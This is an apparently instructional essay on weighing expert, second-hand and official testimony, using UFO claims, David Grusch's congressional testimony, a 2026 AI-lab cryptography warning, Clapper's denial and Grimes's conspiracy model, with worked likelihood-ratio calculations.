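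Trespassing is hard to spot when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne's example is the question of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which calls for palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether a government holds alien craft is a similar question, because answering it would take knowledge of secret records, materials and aircraft design, and perhaps of how life might develop elsewhere. Hardly anyone's career covers all of that, so an assistant should expect even an impressive credential to cover only part of the claim.

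One objection is that outsiders cannot tell where a field ends, so they should defer to people with credentials. Ballantyne concedes that the line between biochemistry and molecular biology is blurry, and Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. Ballantyne also says that he may dismiss astrologers' claims because their methods are unreliable, even though astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks. The LessWrong post *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* objects that this persuades only people who already think the methods are unreliable, and that people could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way.

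But deferring to experts doesn't avoid the problem, because experts can disagree. When a Nobel-winning chemist and a group of cancer doctors contradict each other, a listener has to decide whose field the question belongs to. An outsider can often do this without knowing exactly where one field ends and the other begins. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often tell from a witness's credentials and track record when the witness is testifying outside their expertise. Track records also help with the astrologers, since anyone can count how many of their predictions come true without first judging their methods.

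The objection holds for borderline cases, where an assistant should give the credential partial weight. Experts are also sometimes right outside their own field. Studies refuted Pauling's claims about vitamin C, and would have done so whatever his field. His being a chemist meant only that his Nobel Prizes added little support for them.

### Two former officials on aliens

Paul Hellyer, Canada's defence minister in the 1960s, announced in 2005 that UFOs were real and later said that several alien species had been visiting Earth. By his own account, he was persuaded mainly by *The Day After Roswell*, a book by a retired US Army officer, and a retired American general then told him that the book was true. Hellyer had once had access to military secrets, but his belief came from reading and conversation some forty years later, so apart from the general's assurance, his evidence was available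 to anyone who bought the book.

Haim Eshed ran Israel's military space programme for nearly thirty years. In December 2020, about a decade after he left, he told an Israeli newspaper that the United States and Israel had long been in contact with a "Galactic Federation" of aliens. A book of conversations with him came out around the same time. His credential fits the subject better than Hellyer's, because someone who builds spy satellites understands space technology and hears secrets about it. But he produced no documents or objects and did not show how he had learned of the federation.

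Both men made these statements and may have been sincere, so an assistant need not call either one a liar or a fool. But Hellyer's own account shows that his office did not put him in a position to know whether aliens had visited, and Eshed left open whether his did. As with clearance holders, a few people in such posts would probably endorse alien visits even if there were none. The two endorsements should therefore change an assistant's credence very little.

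### A cryptography warning without published proof

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

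This claim is far more credible than Eshed's, although in both cases well-placed people report something alarming and ask the public to take their word for it. It was more likely to be true to begin with, because cryptographers have found weaknesses in widely used algorithms before, whereas nobody has established a case of alien contact. The testimony is also much better, for four reasons.

The speakers' expertise matches the claim, since the weaknesses are mathematical and both companies employ people to test what their models can do in cryptography. Days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged that research interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. The research gives Anthropic a small track record that outsiders could check.

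The companies are also reporting their own work rather than a story someone told them. They could have made a mistake in the mathematics, but if the two teams really did work separately, both would have to have made the same one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have acted on the claim at their own expense. They now plan to switch their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This is limited evidence, because they would have had to switch eventually, they have yet to do most of the work, and AI companies gain from a reputation for powerful models. But a hurried migration is an expensive way to get publicity, and it makes more sense if the companies believe their own findings.

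The fourth reason is outside confirmation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery is new and valid. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say how it had reached its verdict. By Goldman's reasoning, the confirmation's evidential value depends on whether the centre would have caught an error. If it would confirm 95% of real discoveries and 20% of mistaken ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that the discovery is real by nearly five. If it only repeated what the Americans told it, its agreement adds nothing. The centre has the staff to check such a result, which makes it more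 plausible that its agreement carries weight. However, it has not changed its 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that existing deadlines are not optional.

Other endorsements add less evidence than one might expect from their number. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reported that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster move to the new standards. Two of the eight were Anthropic and OpenAI themselves, and a company can favour faster migration without having checked the discovery.

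It is much less certain which algorithms are affected, because few of the people who discussed this publicly had both access and independence. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, had the competence but only public documents. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He inferred this from the methods that the US National Security Agency told operators to look for, which is reasonable but indirect. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not call the listed algorithms broken, and that the government had not approved any of them for its most sensitive systems.

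Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, did have access. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that his company had received a briefing and told readers to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected. Shostack (2026) records in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the agency's guidelines. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

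An assistant can therefore say that the companies very probably found a real weakness in some cryptography now in use, but it should be less confident about claims that name a particular algorithm. It should not tell users that criminals can now empty their bank accounts, because Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

### A procedure for any credentialed claim

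A model could apply these distinctions in six steps:

1. Split the claim into parts and estimate how probable each part was before this speaker endorsed it.
2. Find the speaker's exact words, and check whether the speaker is asserting the claim or reporting that others believe it.
3. Ask how the speaker came to know, and whether they would have found out if the claim were false.
4. Match the credential to each part of the claim. Note whether it certifies access, competence, authority or a record of accuracy, and give it little weight on the parts it doesn't cover.
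5. Look for what the speaker gains from the claim and what they have done at their own expense because of it. Then look for confirmation from someone who could have caught a mistake.
6. Give a credence for each part, and say what evidence would change it. If steps 3 to 5 turn up nothing, stay close to the estimate from step 1, and don't treat the speaker's weak position as evidence that the claim is false.

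## Second-hand reports and shared sources: the testimony about non-human craft

David Grusch had closer and more recent access to secrets than Paul Hellyer or Haim Eshed, the two former officials who endorsed claims of alien visits. But most of what he told Congress about non-human craft came from other people. The weight of his testimony depends on how those people knew, and on whether they had separate evidence or had all heard the same story.

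### What Grusch saw and what others told him

The House Oversight Committee's hearing transcript, *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2023), is titled with the US government's term for UFOs, usually shortened to UAP. In it, Grusch describes 14 years as an intelligence officer, first in the Air Force and then at the agency that analyses satellite images, where he held a civilian post equivalent to full colonel. From 2019 to 2021 he also represented the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, on the Pentagon's UAP Task Force.

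Grusch's job was unusually relevant to the subject. In 2019 the task force's director asked him to identify every restricted programme that the task force would need to see. Grusch testified that he held all the relevant clearances, and that during this work people told him of a decades-old programme to retrieve crashed craft and copy their technology. Officials refused his request for access, so he knew first-hand about the refusal but not about what the programme contained.

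He acknowledged this in his opening statement: "I am speaking to the facts as I have been told them." When a congressman asked whether the government possessed UAP, he answered "absolutely," citing interviews with more than 40 witnesses over four years. He said he had not seen any bodies, and would say only behind closed doors whether he had seen a craft. Later in the hearing, answering a question about the witnesses' own UAP experiences, he said he had never seen anything personally. He may have meant only that he had never seen a UAP in the sky, so the remark doesn't settle whether he has seen a craft in storage.

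His main claims rest on quite different kinds of knowledge:

| Claim | How Grusch says he knows | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| He held the posts and clearances he described | First-hand | Personnel records |
| Officials refused him access to a programme | First-hand | The officials who refused, and their records |
| Officials retaliated against him | First-hand | A reprisal investigation |
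| Some satellite images had no ordinary explanation he could find | First-hand for the images, his own judgment for the rest | Other analysts with the same images |
| Agencies hid UAP information from Congress | "Direct knowledge", according to his complaint | The inspector general and the intelligence committees |
| The government holds non-human craft | Interviews, plus documents and photographs that sources showed him | Inspection of the sites he named |
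| Recoveries included non-human "biologics" | People he said were still working on the programme | Laboratory tests |

The last two claims made him famous, and his public evidence for them is what other people told or showed him. The documents and photographs could make that evidence much stronger than hearsay, but only if someone has established that they are genuine and show what his sources said they show.

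At the hearing, Representative Eric Burlison suggested a way that everyone involved could be honest but wrong. One agency's secret aircraft could crash, and a second agency that knew nothing about it could recover the wreck and think it looked alien. Grusch replied that he knew of no such case.

### What the inspector general found credible

The intelligence community's inspector general, who investigates wrongdoing in the spy agencies, did use the words "urgent and credible", but about a much narrower claim than Grusch's supporters often suggest. Grusch's lawyers filed his complaint, *Disclosure of Urgent Concern(s); Complaint of Reprisal*, in May 2022. The complaint, which never mentions craft, bodies or aliens, alleges that parts of the intelligence community deliberately kept classified UAP information from Congress. It also alleges that Grusch suffered reprisals after he raised this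 with the Defense Department's own inspector general in 2021.

Four days after Grusch went public in June 2023, his lawyers wrote that the inspector general had found his claim that information was concealed from Congress to be urgent and credible. They took no position on what that information was, according to their statement in The Debrief's *Compass Rose Attorneys Formally End Association with UAP Whistleblower David Grusch*. Later that year the inspector general, Thomas Monheim, told Representative Tim Burchett that his office had not conducted any audit, inspection, evaluation or review of the alleged programmes, according to The Hill's *GOP rep renews UFO ‘cover-up’ claim after Intel watchdog response*. Burchett called this a cover-up, but it does at least mean that nobody can cite the office as having checked whether the craft exist.

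Proof that officials hid information from Congress would still count a little towards the claim that they have an alien craft, since they would presumably hide that too. But officials also hide ordinary things. If there is a 30% chance that they would hide information from Congress even without a craft, proof that they did so multiplies the odds of a craft by about three at most.

The Pentagon responded that it had found no "verifiable information to substantiate" the claims, as ABC7 reported. NASA said it had no credible evidence of extraterrestrial life and none that UAP are extraterrestrial. NASA's statement is only weak evidence against Grusch's claim, because a space agency might well know nothing about a secret military programme. The Pentagon was much better placed to find such a programme, but its statement covered only what its investigators had been able to verify by then.

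### Pilots who saw something they could not explain

David Fravor, a retired Navy commander who testified beside Grusch, described something he had seen himself. On 14 November 2004, off San Diego, he and three others in two jets watched a smooth white object for about five minutes. It was about 40 feet long, had no wings and looked like a Tic Tac mint. It darted above a patch of churning water and climbed as Fravor descended towards it. When he came within half a mile, it accelerated out of sight. Another crew took off afterwards and recorded a 90-second infrared video.

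The reports of four trained observers on a clear day are good evidence that something was there, but much weaker evidence of what it was. Part of the story's persuasiveness also comes from things Fravor did not see. An air controller told him that the object had reappeared about 60 miles away in less than a minute. If the second radar contact was the same object, it traveled at more than 3,600 miles per hour. Fravor infers that the technology was far beyond anything the United States had or would have within 10 to 20 years. Yet he also gave the committee good advice for witnesses: they should write down the facts and not speculate about what the object was, because speculating will sway them.

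Ryan Graves, a former Navy fighter pilot, gave both first-hand and second-hand testimony. He reported that his squadron had detected unknown objects on radar and other sensors. But his most vivid story, about a dark cube inside a clear sphere that passed within 50 feet of a jet, came from the pilot who nearly hit it. His account of a red object almost the size of a football field over a California air base came from a witness who had contacted his organisation. Someone weighing the hearing therefore has to classify each statement, rather than each witness, as first-hand or second-hand.

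The pilots' testimony also does little to confirm Grusch's, because they could have seen a strange object over the Pacific in 2004 whether or not any government had ever recovered one.

### Why shared sources matter

If Grusch's 40 witnesses were independent and each one's testimony had a likelihood ratio of only two, their combined ratio would be about a trillion, enough to overcome any reasonable prior. Anyone who remains unconvinced must therefore think that the witnesses are far from independent, or that many of them know almost nothing about the matter.

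A smaller case shows how much independence is worth. Suppose five people make the same claim, each with a likelihood ratio of ten. If they are independent, their combined ratio is:

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

A claim with a prior of one in a million would rise to about 9%. If all five instead heard it from one informant, whose testimony has a ratio of ten, and have no other evidence, the combined ratio stays near ten and the probability rises to only about one in 100,000.

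A example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the informant would tell the story 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Each listener repeats it 90% of the time after hearing it, and would invent the same story 1% of the time without hearing it. One listener's testimony is then 8.3 times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. A second listener raises that ratio to just under ten, and more listeners can't raise it past ten, because they only make it more certain that the informant told the story, without making the informant more reliable.

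So the useful number is how many original sources stand behind the witnesses. If 40 people all make the claim, each original source has a ratio of ten, and the prior is one in a million, the results are:

| Original sources behind the 40 | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 1 million | 50% |
| 8 | 100 million | 99% |

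A listener seldom knows how many sources there are, and even a small chance that the witnesses share one greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the listener is 90% sure that the five witnesses are independent but sees a 10% chance that all five are faithfully repeating one informant. The likelihood ratio is then about 16, not the 90,000 or so that one might expect. Even if the listener is 99% sure, it is only about 72. If the claim is false, five independent sources would all make the same mistake about once in three million cases, whereas a single informant would mislead all five people one time in 20. Five matching false reports therefore almost always come from a shared source, and the listener has to allow for that possibility before treating the match as strong evidence.

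An investigator can test for a shared source by asking each witness who told them, when, and what they knew before. Identical odd details or identical mistakes suggest copying. A detail that one witness could not have learned from the others, and that somebody later confirms, would be good evidence of independence. Grusch says that some of his sources had first-hand knowledge and took it to the inspector general. If even six of them were independent and the testimony of each had a likelihood ratio of ten, that would matter a great deal. The public can't check whether they were independent because it doesn't know who they are.

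### What AARO found when it traced the stories

The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates UAP reports. At Congress's request, it also reviewed official investigations since 1945. Its *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) draws on classified and open archives and about 30 interviews. The report found no evidence that any investigation had ever confirmed an alien craft, and no empirical evidence that the government or private companies had been copying alien technology.

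The most informative cases are the individual stories that AARO traced to their origin. One interviewee said that a former officer had described touching an alien spacecraft. The officer denied this on the record. He didn't remember the conversation, but he did recall a story about touching an F-117 stealth fighter, which the interviewee might have misunderstood. Another interviewee believed he had watched a test of alien technology at a government site. AARO found an ordinary test that matched his account in time, place and description. A supposed fragment of a crashed craft turned out to be a manufactured alloy, mostly magnesium, zinc and bismuth.

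In many cases the interviewees named real secret programmes but wrongly said they involved aliens. Someone who correctly names a secret programme sounds like an insider, so listeners may trust the rest of the story. But people can learn that a programme exists without learning what it does. AARO noted that none of its interviewees had first-hand knowledge of the alleged alien programmes.

Scientific American's *What Really Happened at the Pentagon’s Once-Hidden UFO Office?* quotes AARO's conclusion that the belief was largely the result of "circular reporting" within a group of people who held it despite a lack of evidence. In circular reporting, people repeat a story to one another until it seems to have many sources. In a statement reproduced by The Black Vault, AARO added that a small group had repeated inaccurate claims for decades, and that most members did so without malice. Sean Kirkpatrick,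 who directed AARO until shortly before the history came out, wrote in Scientific American that the information often traced back to the same small group.

The hearing record shows some of the connections. Fravor testified that Luis Elizondo, who had led a Pentagon UFO programme, left government and joined Christopher Mellon in a private organisation. The two worked with the journalist Leslie Kean on the 2017 *New York Times* articles that revived interest in the subject. Kean was also one of the two reporters who broke Grusch's story in 2023. These connections are a reason to ask where each person's information came from before counting their agreement as several pieces of evidence. They don't show that any of them got their information from one another, since people who care about a neglected subject tend to know each other.

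AARO's interviewees and Grusch's witnesses also overlap. About 30 people had come to AARO by the time of the hearing, and Grusch said he had interviewed a few of them too. An assistant should count those few people, and AARO's findings about them, only once. But Grusch had 40 witnesses, so AARO may have explained what some of them believed without ever meeting the others. The dispute now depends largely on whether any of those others saw anything themselves.

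### Mellon's rebuttal

Mellon, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for intelligence, attacked AARO's history in *The Pentagon's New UAP Report is Seriously Flawed*, published in The Debrief in April 2024. He called the history the most error-ridden government report he could recall. It gives the wrong date for the 1947 sighting that began the modern UFO era. It also lists the Apollo moon missions among the projects that people mistook for UFOs, without citing a case. AARO appeared to think that the Air Force's old UFO files ran to about 65,000 pages, but they total about 130,000.

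Mellon also had more serious complaints. AARO left out whole agencies with known UAP records, such as the National Security Agency. He argued that it had also failed to describe any official efforts to hide information or manipulate public opinion, as Congress had required. He thought Congress should never have asked AARO to investigate claims of recovered craft, because critics will not be satisfied when an office inside the Pentagon clears its own superiors. He argued that such a big secret would come out only through the president or an independent congressional investigation.

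These objections weaken AARO's general conclusion much more than its individual findings. An office that overlooked half of an archive could have overlooked other things, and one that reports to the Pentagon's leaders might not learn what they wanted to hide, although AARO says that every organisation gave it full access. But the date of a 1947 sighting has no bearing on what the metal sample is made of, and the officer who denied touching a spacecraft was the supposed source of that story. So even if a reader ignores AARO's overall denial, some of the evidence that made the claim seem plausible is gone.

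Mellon wrote that UAP matter whatever the truth about recovered craft, partly because unidentified drones have been intruding on military bases. Later that year, in a submission to Congress, Mellon (2024) asked for full cooperation across agencies so that investigators could reach an accurate understanding. His rebuttal is a strong argument for a better investigation, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that the government has an alien craft.

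### Sincere witnesses whom others deceived

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had planted some of the stories. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada. He later told Pentagon investigators that he had done it to protect the stealth aircraft being developed there.

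The newspaper also reported that, for decades, some new commanders of highly secret Air Force programmes were given a picture of what looked like a flying saucer during their induction. Their superiors told them they were joining an effort to copy its technology and ordered them never to mention it again. Many never learned that the story was false. Investigators believed the practice had reached hundreds of people, but had not established whether it began as a loyalty test, a hazing ritual or something else. The defense secretary's office ordered it to stop in 2023.

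An officer who went through this would make an excellent witness by most standards. He held the clearance, attended a formal briefing and signed a secrecy agreement. Years later, he could sincerely tell an investigator that he had direct knowledge of the programme. A colleague who had received the same briefing would confirm his account, even if the two had never met. The investigator might then record two independent first-hand witnesses, even though both had seen the same fake picture. Secrecy also kept them from asking anyone about the picture and discovering that it was fake.

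In the earlier example of a witness with a likelihood ratio of 200, the chance that someone had deceived the witness was only 0.1%. If the witness comes from a group that received false briefings, that chance might be 5%. The total probability of a false report then rises from 0.5% to 5.4%, and the ratio falls from 200 to about 19. Proving that the witness is honest would again make little difference.

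This explanation of Grusch's testimony is possible but unproven, because nobody has shown publicly that his sources were among the officers who received these briefings. The *Journal* also reported that the Pentagon had left the deception out of AARO's 2024 history. Mellon was right that the history omitted official efforts to mislead, although in this case officials had been spreading the alien story.

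### The 2026 releases and the meaning of "unresolved"

In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to identify and declassify their records on UFOs and extraterrestrials. The first release, on 8 May, contained more than 160 files, including pilots' reports, videos and transcripts from the Apollo missions. Seven more releases had followed by 20 November, and none of the eight has produced a confirmed alien craft or body.

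Meanwhile, the advocates kept up the pressure. On 9 June Grusch appeared at a press event with three members of Congress, Anna Paulina Luna, Burchett and Burlison. According to *If This Is My Final Duty of Public Service* (Giese, 2026), the speakers asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers and more congressional access to programmes that may lie outside normal oversight. Grusch also described several kinds of alien life that he said the government knew about, and that autumn he told a second-hand story about reptilian aliens. Neither account adds an independent source, because both come through the same witness.

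The Pentagon described the files in the first release as unresolved cases, meaning that the government could not determine what the objects were. Usually this means that the data fit several explanations and nobody can choose between them, not that the government is admitting something extraordinary happened. Suppose a camera films a bright dot that crosses one degree of sky each second, but nobody knows how far away it was. At a distance of one kilometre, it was moving at about 17 metres per second, which is possible for a balloon in a strong wind. At 100 kilometres, it was moving at about 1,700 metres per second, or five times the speed of sound. The video fits both possibilities, and nobody can tell which is right without knowing the distance.

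Some items in the archive aren't especially mysterious. The September release included a 1952 film that a panel of scientists examined in 1953 and judged most likely to show a flock of birds. The October release contained a 2002 statement about the supposed 1947 crash at Roswell. Publishing the statement confirms that it is in the government's files but does not make a 55-year-old memory more accurate.

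AARO believes that better data would show most unresolved cases to be ordinary, and its track record gives some support for this. Its *Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2024) covers 757 new reports. AARO resolved 118 cases during the reporting period and another 174 by publication, and all 292 were ordinary objects such as balloons, birds, drones, satellites or aircraft. But analysts resolve the easy cases first, so the remaining cases may differ from the resolved ones.

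An opinion article in The Hill supports this point with a study of UFO reports that the Battelle institute carried out for the Air Force in the 1950s. Analysts could not explain a larger share of the better reports, including 33% of those rated "excellent". If cases stayed open only because of poor data, that share should have fallen as quality rose. The result is a real difficulty for the claim that every good case gets solved, but less so for the claim that the objects were ordinary. A report can be excellent in the sense that a reliable person described the sighting clearly, and still lack the distance or radar track needed to identify the object.

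Balloons and birds seen through poor cameras produce many unresolved cases, so a typical unresolved case has a likelihood ratio close to one as evidence for alien craft. The ratio could be much higher if several good sensors recorded the object at a known distance and analysts had ruled out the ordinary explanations.

### What secrecy can explain

The disclosure advocates' best argument is that secrecy rules stop witnesses from showing their evidence. Grusch could go to prison for revealing classified information, and he answered many of the most important questions at the hearing by offering to reply in a closed session. Members of Congress complained that officials had denied them a secure room to hear him in. Graves testified that every UAP video since 2021 has been classified secret or higher. Mellon cites a 2020 classification guide that forbids officials from revealing even when and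 where a sighting took place. However, Grusch told the committee he had helped write that guide and thought it fair, although he blamed a lazy attitude for the failure to declassify more videos.

The argument works against people who treat the lack of public proof as decisive. If the government had a craft and kept it well hidden, the public would probably have seen no proof by now. If the probability of seeing no proof is 90% in that case and 100% if there is no craft, the lack of proof has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which barely lowers the odds that the government has a craft.

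Secrecy doesn't support the claim that the craft are non-human. A witness bound by secrecy rules would say "I can't show you" whether the hidden evidence was a spacecraft, a secret drone or a misunderstanding. The rules explain why the evidence is missing, but the claim remains about as probable as it was before. Advocates are wrong to treat each refusal to release something as further evidence that it is extraordinary, because agencies refuse to release ordinary secrets all the time.

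Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for missing evidence when people with access have not seen it either. Grusch told the committee that he had spent more than eleven hours with the staff or members of the two congressional intelligence committees, and had given the inspector general the exact locations of the craft. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, said in August 2023 that he had never seen evidence to support the claims. Advocates can reply that the programme is hidden from such people too, and some very restricted programmes are known to few people. But each additional person who must be kept out makes the secret harder to keep and the claim somewhat less probable.

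Inspecting the sites that Grusch named could settle much of this without publishing any secrets. Investigators from outside the Pentagon, with full clearances and the power to enter without warning, could have independent laboratories test whatever they found. A confirmed non-human object would be far stronger evidence than another 40 interviews. If the inspectors found ordinary aircraft or empty rooms, Grusch might still have reported honestly what people told him, but his sources would lose most of their credibility.

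## Official denials and conspiracy claims

The claim that officials are hiding alien craft is also a conspiracy claim, meaning a claim that two or more people planned something together and kept their part in it secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, uses a similar definition, limited to powerful people, and points out that meeting it does not make a claim false. For example, the Watergate burglary was a conspiracy, as are price-fixing cartels.

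Conspiracy claims are hard to judge because the people best placed to know the truth are often the ones accused. They usually deny the claim, and an assistant has to decide how much weight to give the denial.

### When a denial counts as evidence

A denial is evidence against a claim only to the extent that officials would have spoken differently if the claim were true. Suppose a ministry would deny a plot 90% of the time if the plot were real and 99% of the time if it were not. The denial's likelihood ratio is about 0.91, so someone who thought the plot was 20% likely should lower that only to about 18.5%. People often answer such a denial with "they would say that, wouldn't they?" This is a good reason to ignore the denial, but it doesn't make the plot any more likely.

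Suppose that an outside inspector will see the ministry's files next week and a false denial would end several careers. If the ministry would deny a real plot only 10% of the time under these conditions, the same denial lowers the credence from 20% to about 2.5%. A denial therefore deserves more weight when it is specific, when someone could soon catch a lie, and when the official was free to say nothing.

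American agencies often respond to claims by saying that they can "neither confirm nor deny" them. The CIA made the phrase famous in the 1970s, when a journalist asked about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. If an agency gives this answer whether or not a claim is true, the answer provides no evidence either way, which is its purpose.

### Clapper's answer to the Senate

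On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir," then added "not wittingly." In June the *Guardian* published a secret court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. It required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Clapper told an interviewer he had given the least untruthful answer he could. He later apologised to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" reply and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

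Even at the time, Clapper's denial was weak evidence that the programme did not exist. An honest yes would have revealed a classified programme on live television, and refusing to answer would have hinted at one. Suppose he would have said no 60% of the time if the programme existed and 95% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, so a listener who was 75% confident that the programme existed should have dropped to about 65%.

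Earlier evidence justified starting that high. *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records. Wyden received classified briefings as a member of the intelligence committee, and in 2011 he had warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. A senator in that position who asks such a question in public probably knows the answer. An assistant asked about it in March 2013 should have said that bulk collection was more likely than not, despite Clapper's denial. His false answer is a poor reason to assume that officials lie in general, since few questions force them to choose between lying and revealing classified information.

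### Keeley's argument about growing cover-ups

In his 1999 essay *Of Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Brian Keeley gave the best-known argument against believing old conspiracy claims. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, explains that the argument concerns "mature" claims, which have been around for a while and have been investigated. If an inquiry finds nothing, a believer can say that the investigators are part of the plot. If newspapers then find nothing, they must be part of it too. The believer eventually has to distrust so many people that they can't have confidence in anything, including the evidence that made them suspicious.

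Bayes' rule shows how much a conspiracy claim's probability falls each time another institution finds nothing. Suppose a claim starts at 10%, and an inquiry, the press and a court each find nothing. All three would certainly find nothing if there were no plot, while each would have a 20% chance of missing it or covering it up if there were one. The combined likelihood ratio is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, which lowers the claim's probability to about one in 1,100.

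That calculation assumes the three are independent, but denials can share a source just as witnesses can. In a country where one party controls the inquiry, the press and the courts, the party's decision to hide the plot would probably silence all three. If the chance of the inquiry finding nothing is still 20%, but the press and the court would then each follow it 90% of the time, the claim's probability falls only to about 2%.

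Keeley also doubted that large organisations can keep highly damaging secrets. Some people believed that the federal agency responsible for firearms had a role in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Keeley found it impossible to believe that, if it had, none of its local staff would have told anyone, even a lover or a relative. Hagen replies that Keeley is only reporting his own disbelief, and that a lover who is told a secret may not repeat it.

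A confession does not always settle whether a conspiracy took place. Lloyd Jowers said he had played a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury agreed, but the government dismissed the verdict and the press paid little attention. Hagen says that "someone would have talked" is a weak argument against a conspiracy when people have talked and nobody can tell whether to believe them. He does not offer Jowers's confession as proof of a government plot, since many confessions to famous crimes are plainly dubious.

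### The reply that each claim needs its own hearing

Hagen describes two objections that David Coady, another philosopher, makes to the idea that conspiracies tend to fail. First, nobody can count the secrets that have been kept, so nobody knows what share of conspiracies come to light. Second, a conspiracy can succeed and still be exposed, because many plots need secrecy only until they achieve their aim. Hagen concedes that exposure, rather than failure, is the relevant test for an old claim that still lacks proof. But he adds that people who need a secret to last for decades may plan and guard it better than people who need it to last only a few months.

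The philosophical debate over conspiracy theories is between generalists, who think that such theories typically ought not to be believed, and particularists, who think that each one needs judging on its own evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, a collection of essays that Coady published in 2006 brought the debate to a wider audience. In *Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously* (2016), Dentith takes the particularist side and argues that generalists ignore the many particular reasons why a conspiracy is sometimes the best explanation of an event. Dentith also argues, in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* (2016), that the supposed unlikelihood of conspiracy theories depends on how people define them. True conspiracies are common if the definition covers every secret plan, but rare if it covers only the wild cases.

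The particularists are right that calling something a conspiracy theory does not refute it. But judging a claim on its evidence still requires a prior, which has to come from similar claims, and "conspiracy claims" is far too broad a category to use. An assistant can be generous to a claim that a company hid bad test results, because many claims like it have been proved in court, and sceptical of a claim that doctors in dozens of rival countries are all hiding a cure for cancer, because no claim like it has been. It doesn't need a rule about conspiracy theories as such to do this.

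### Grimes's model of how long a secret lasts

Grimes tried to replace intuitions about secrecy with a formula. It assumes that the plotters try to keep the secret, that each has the same small chance of giving it away in any year, and that one leak is enough to expose the plot. For a plot that needs a constant number of people, the probability L of exposure within t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

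Here N is the number of people who know the secret, p is each person's chance of leaking it in a year, and φ is the chance that at least one of them leaks it.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals. The lowest estimate came from PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Snowden revealed. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA staff knew about it and that it had a 50% chance of being exposed within its six-year lifetime, which gives a p of about four in a million. He realised that far fewer people would really have known, but counting more people lowers p, and he wanted to be generous to conspirators.

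His treatment of the moon landings shows how the formula works. NASA employed 411,000 people at its peak in 1965. If all of them knew that the landings were fake, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be:

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^411,000 ≈ 0.81

The probability of exposure then passes 95% after 3.68 years. Grimes concluded that plots with hundreds of thousands of members would collapse within about five years, and that even a few thousand people could not keep a secret for more than a few decades.

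Grimes's *Correction* (2016), published five weeks later, fixed the formula for plots whose membership changes over time. In the original formula, the probability that a plot had already been exposed could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. The error did not affect plots of constant size, such as the example above. Grimes later used the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

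The formula uses φ, the chance of at least one leak in a year, where it should use the average number of leaks per year. Because φ can't exceed one, even a plot that included everyone on Earth would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Using the average number of leaks would cut the figure for a faked moon landing from 3.7 years to 1.8. The error overstates how long secrets last, so correcting it would strengthen the case against huge plots.

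The choice of N and p does much more damage. Most NASA employees built parts or kept accounts and would not have needed to know about a hoax. The FBI's forensic laboratory, another of the three scandals, gives a p about 60 times higher than PRISM does. These are the chances that Grimes's formula gives of a faked landing coming to light within 50 years:

| People who had to know | With p from PRISM | With p from the FBI scandal |
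|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 46% |
| 500 | 10% | 99.7% |
| 5,000 | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| 411,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

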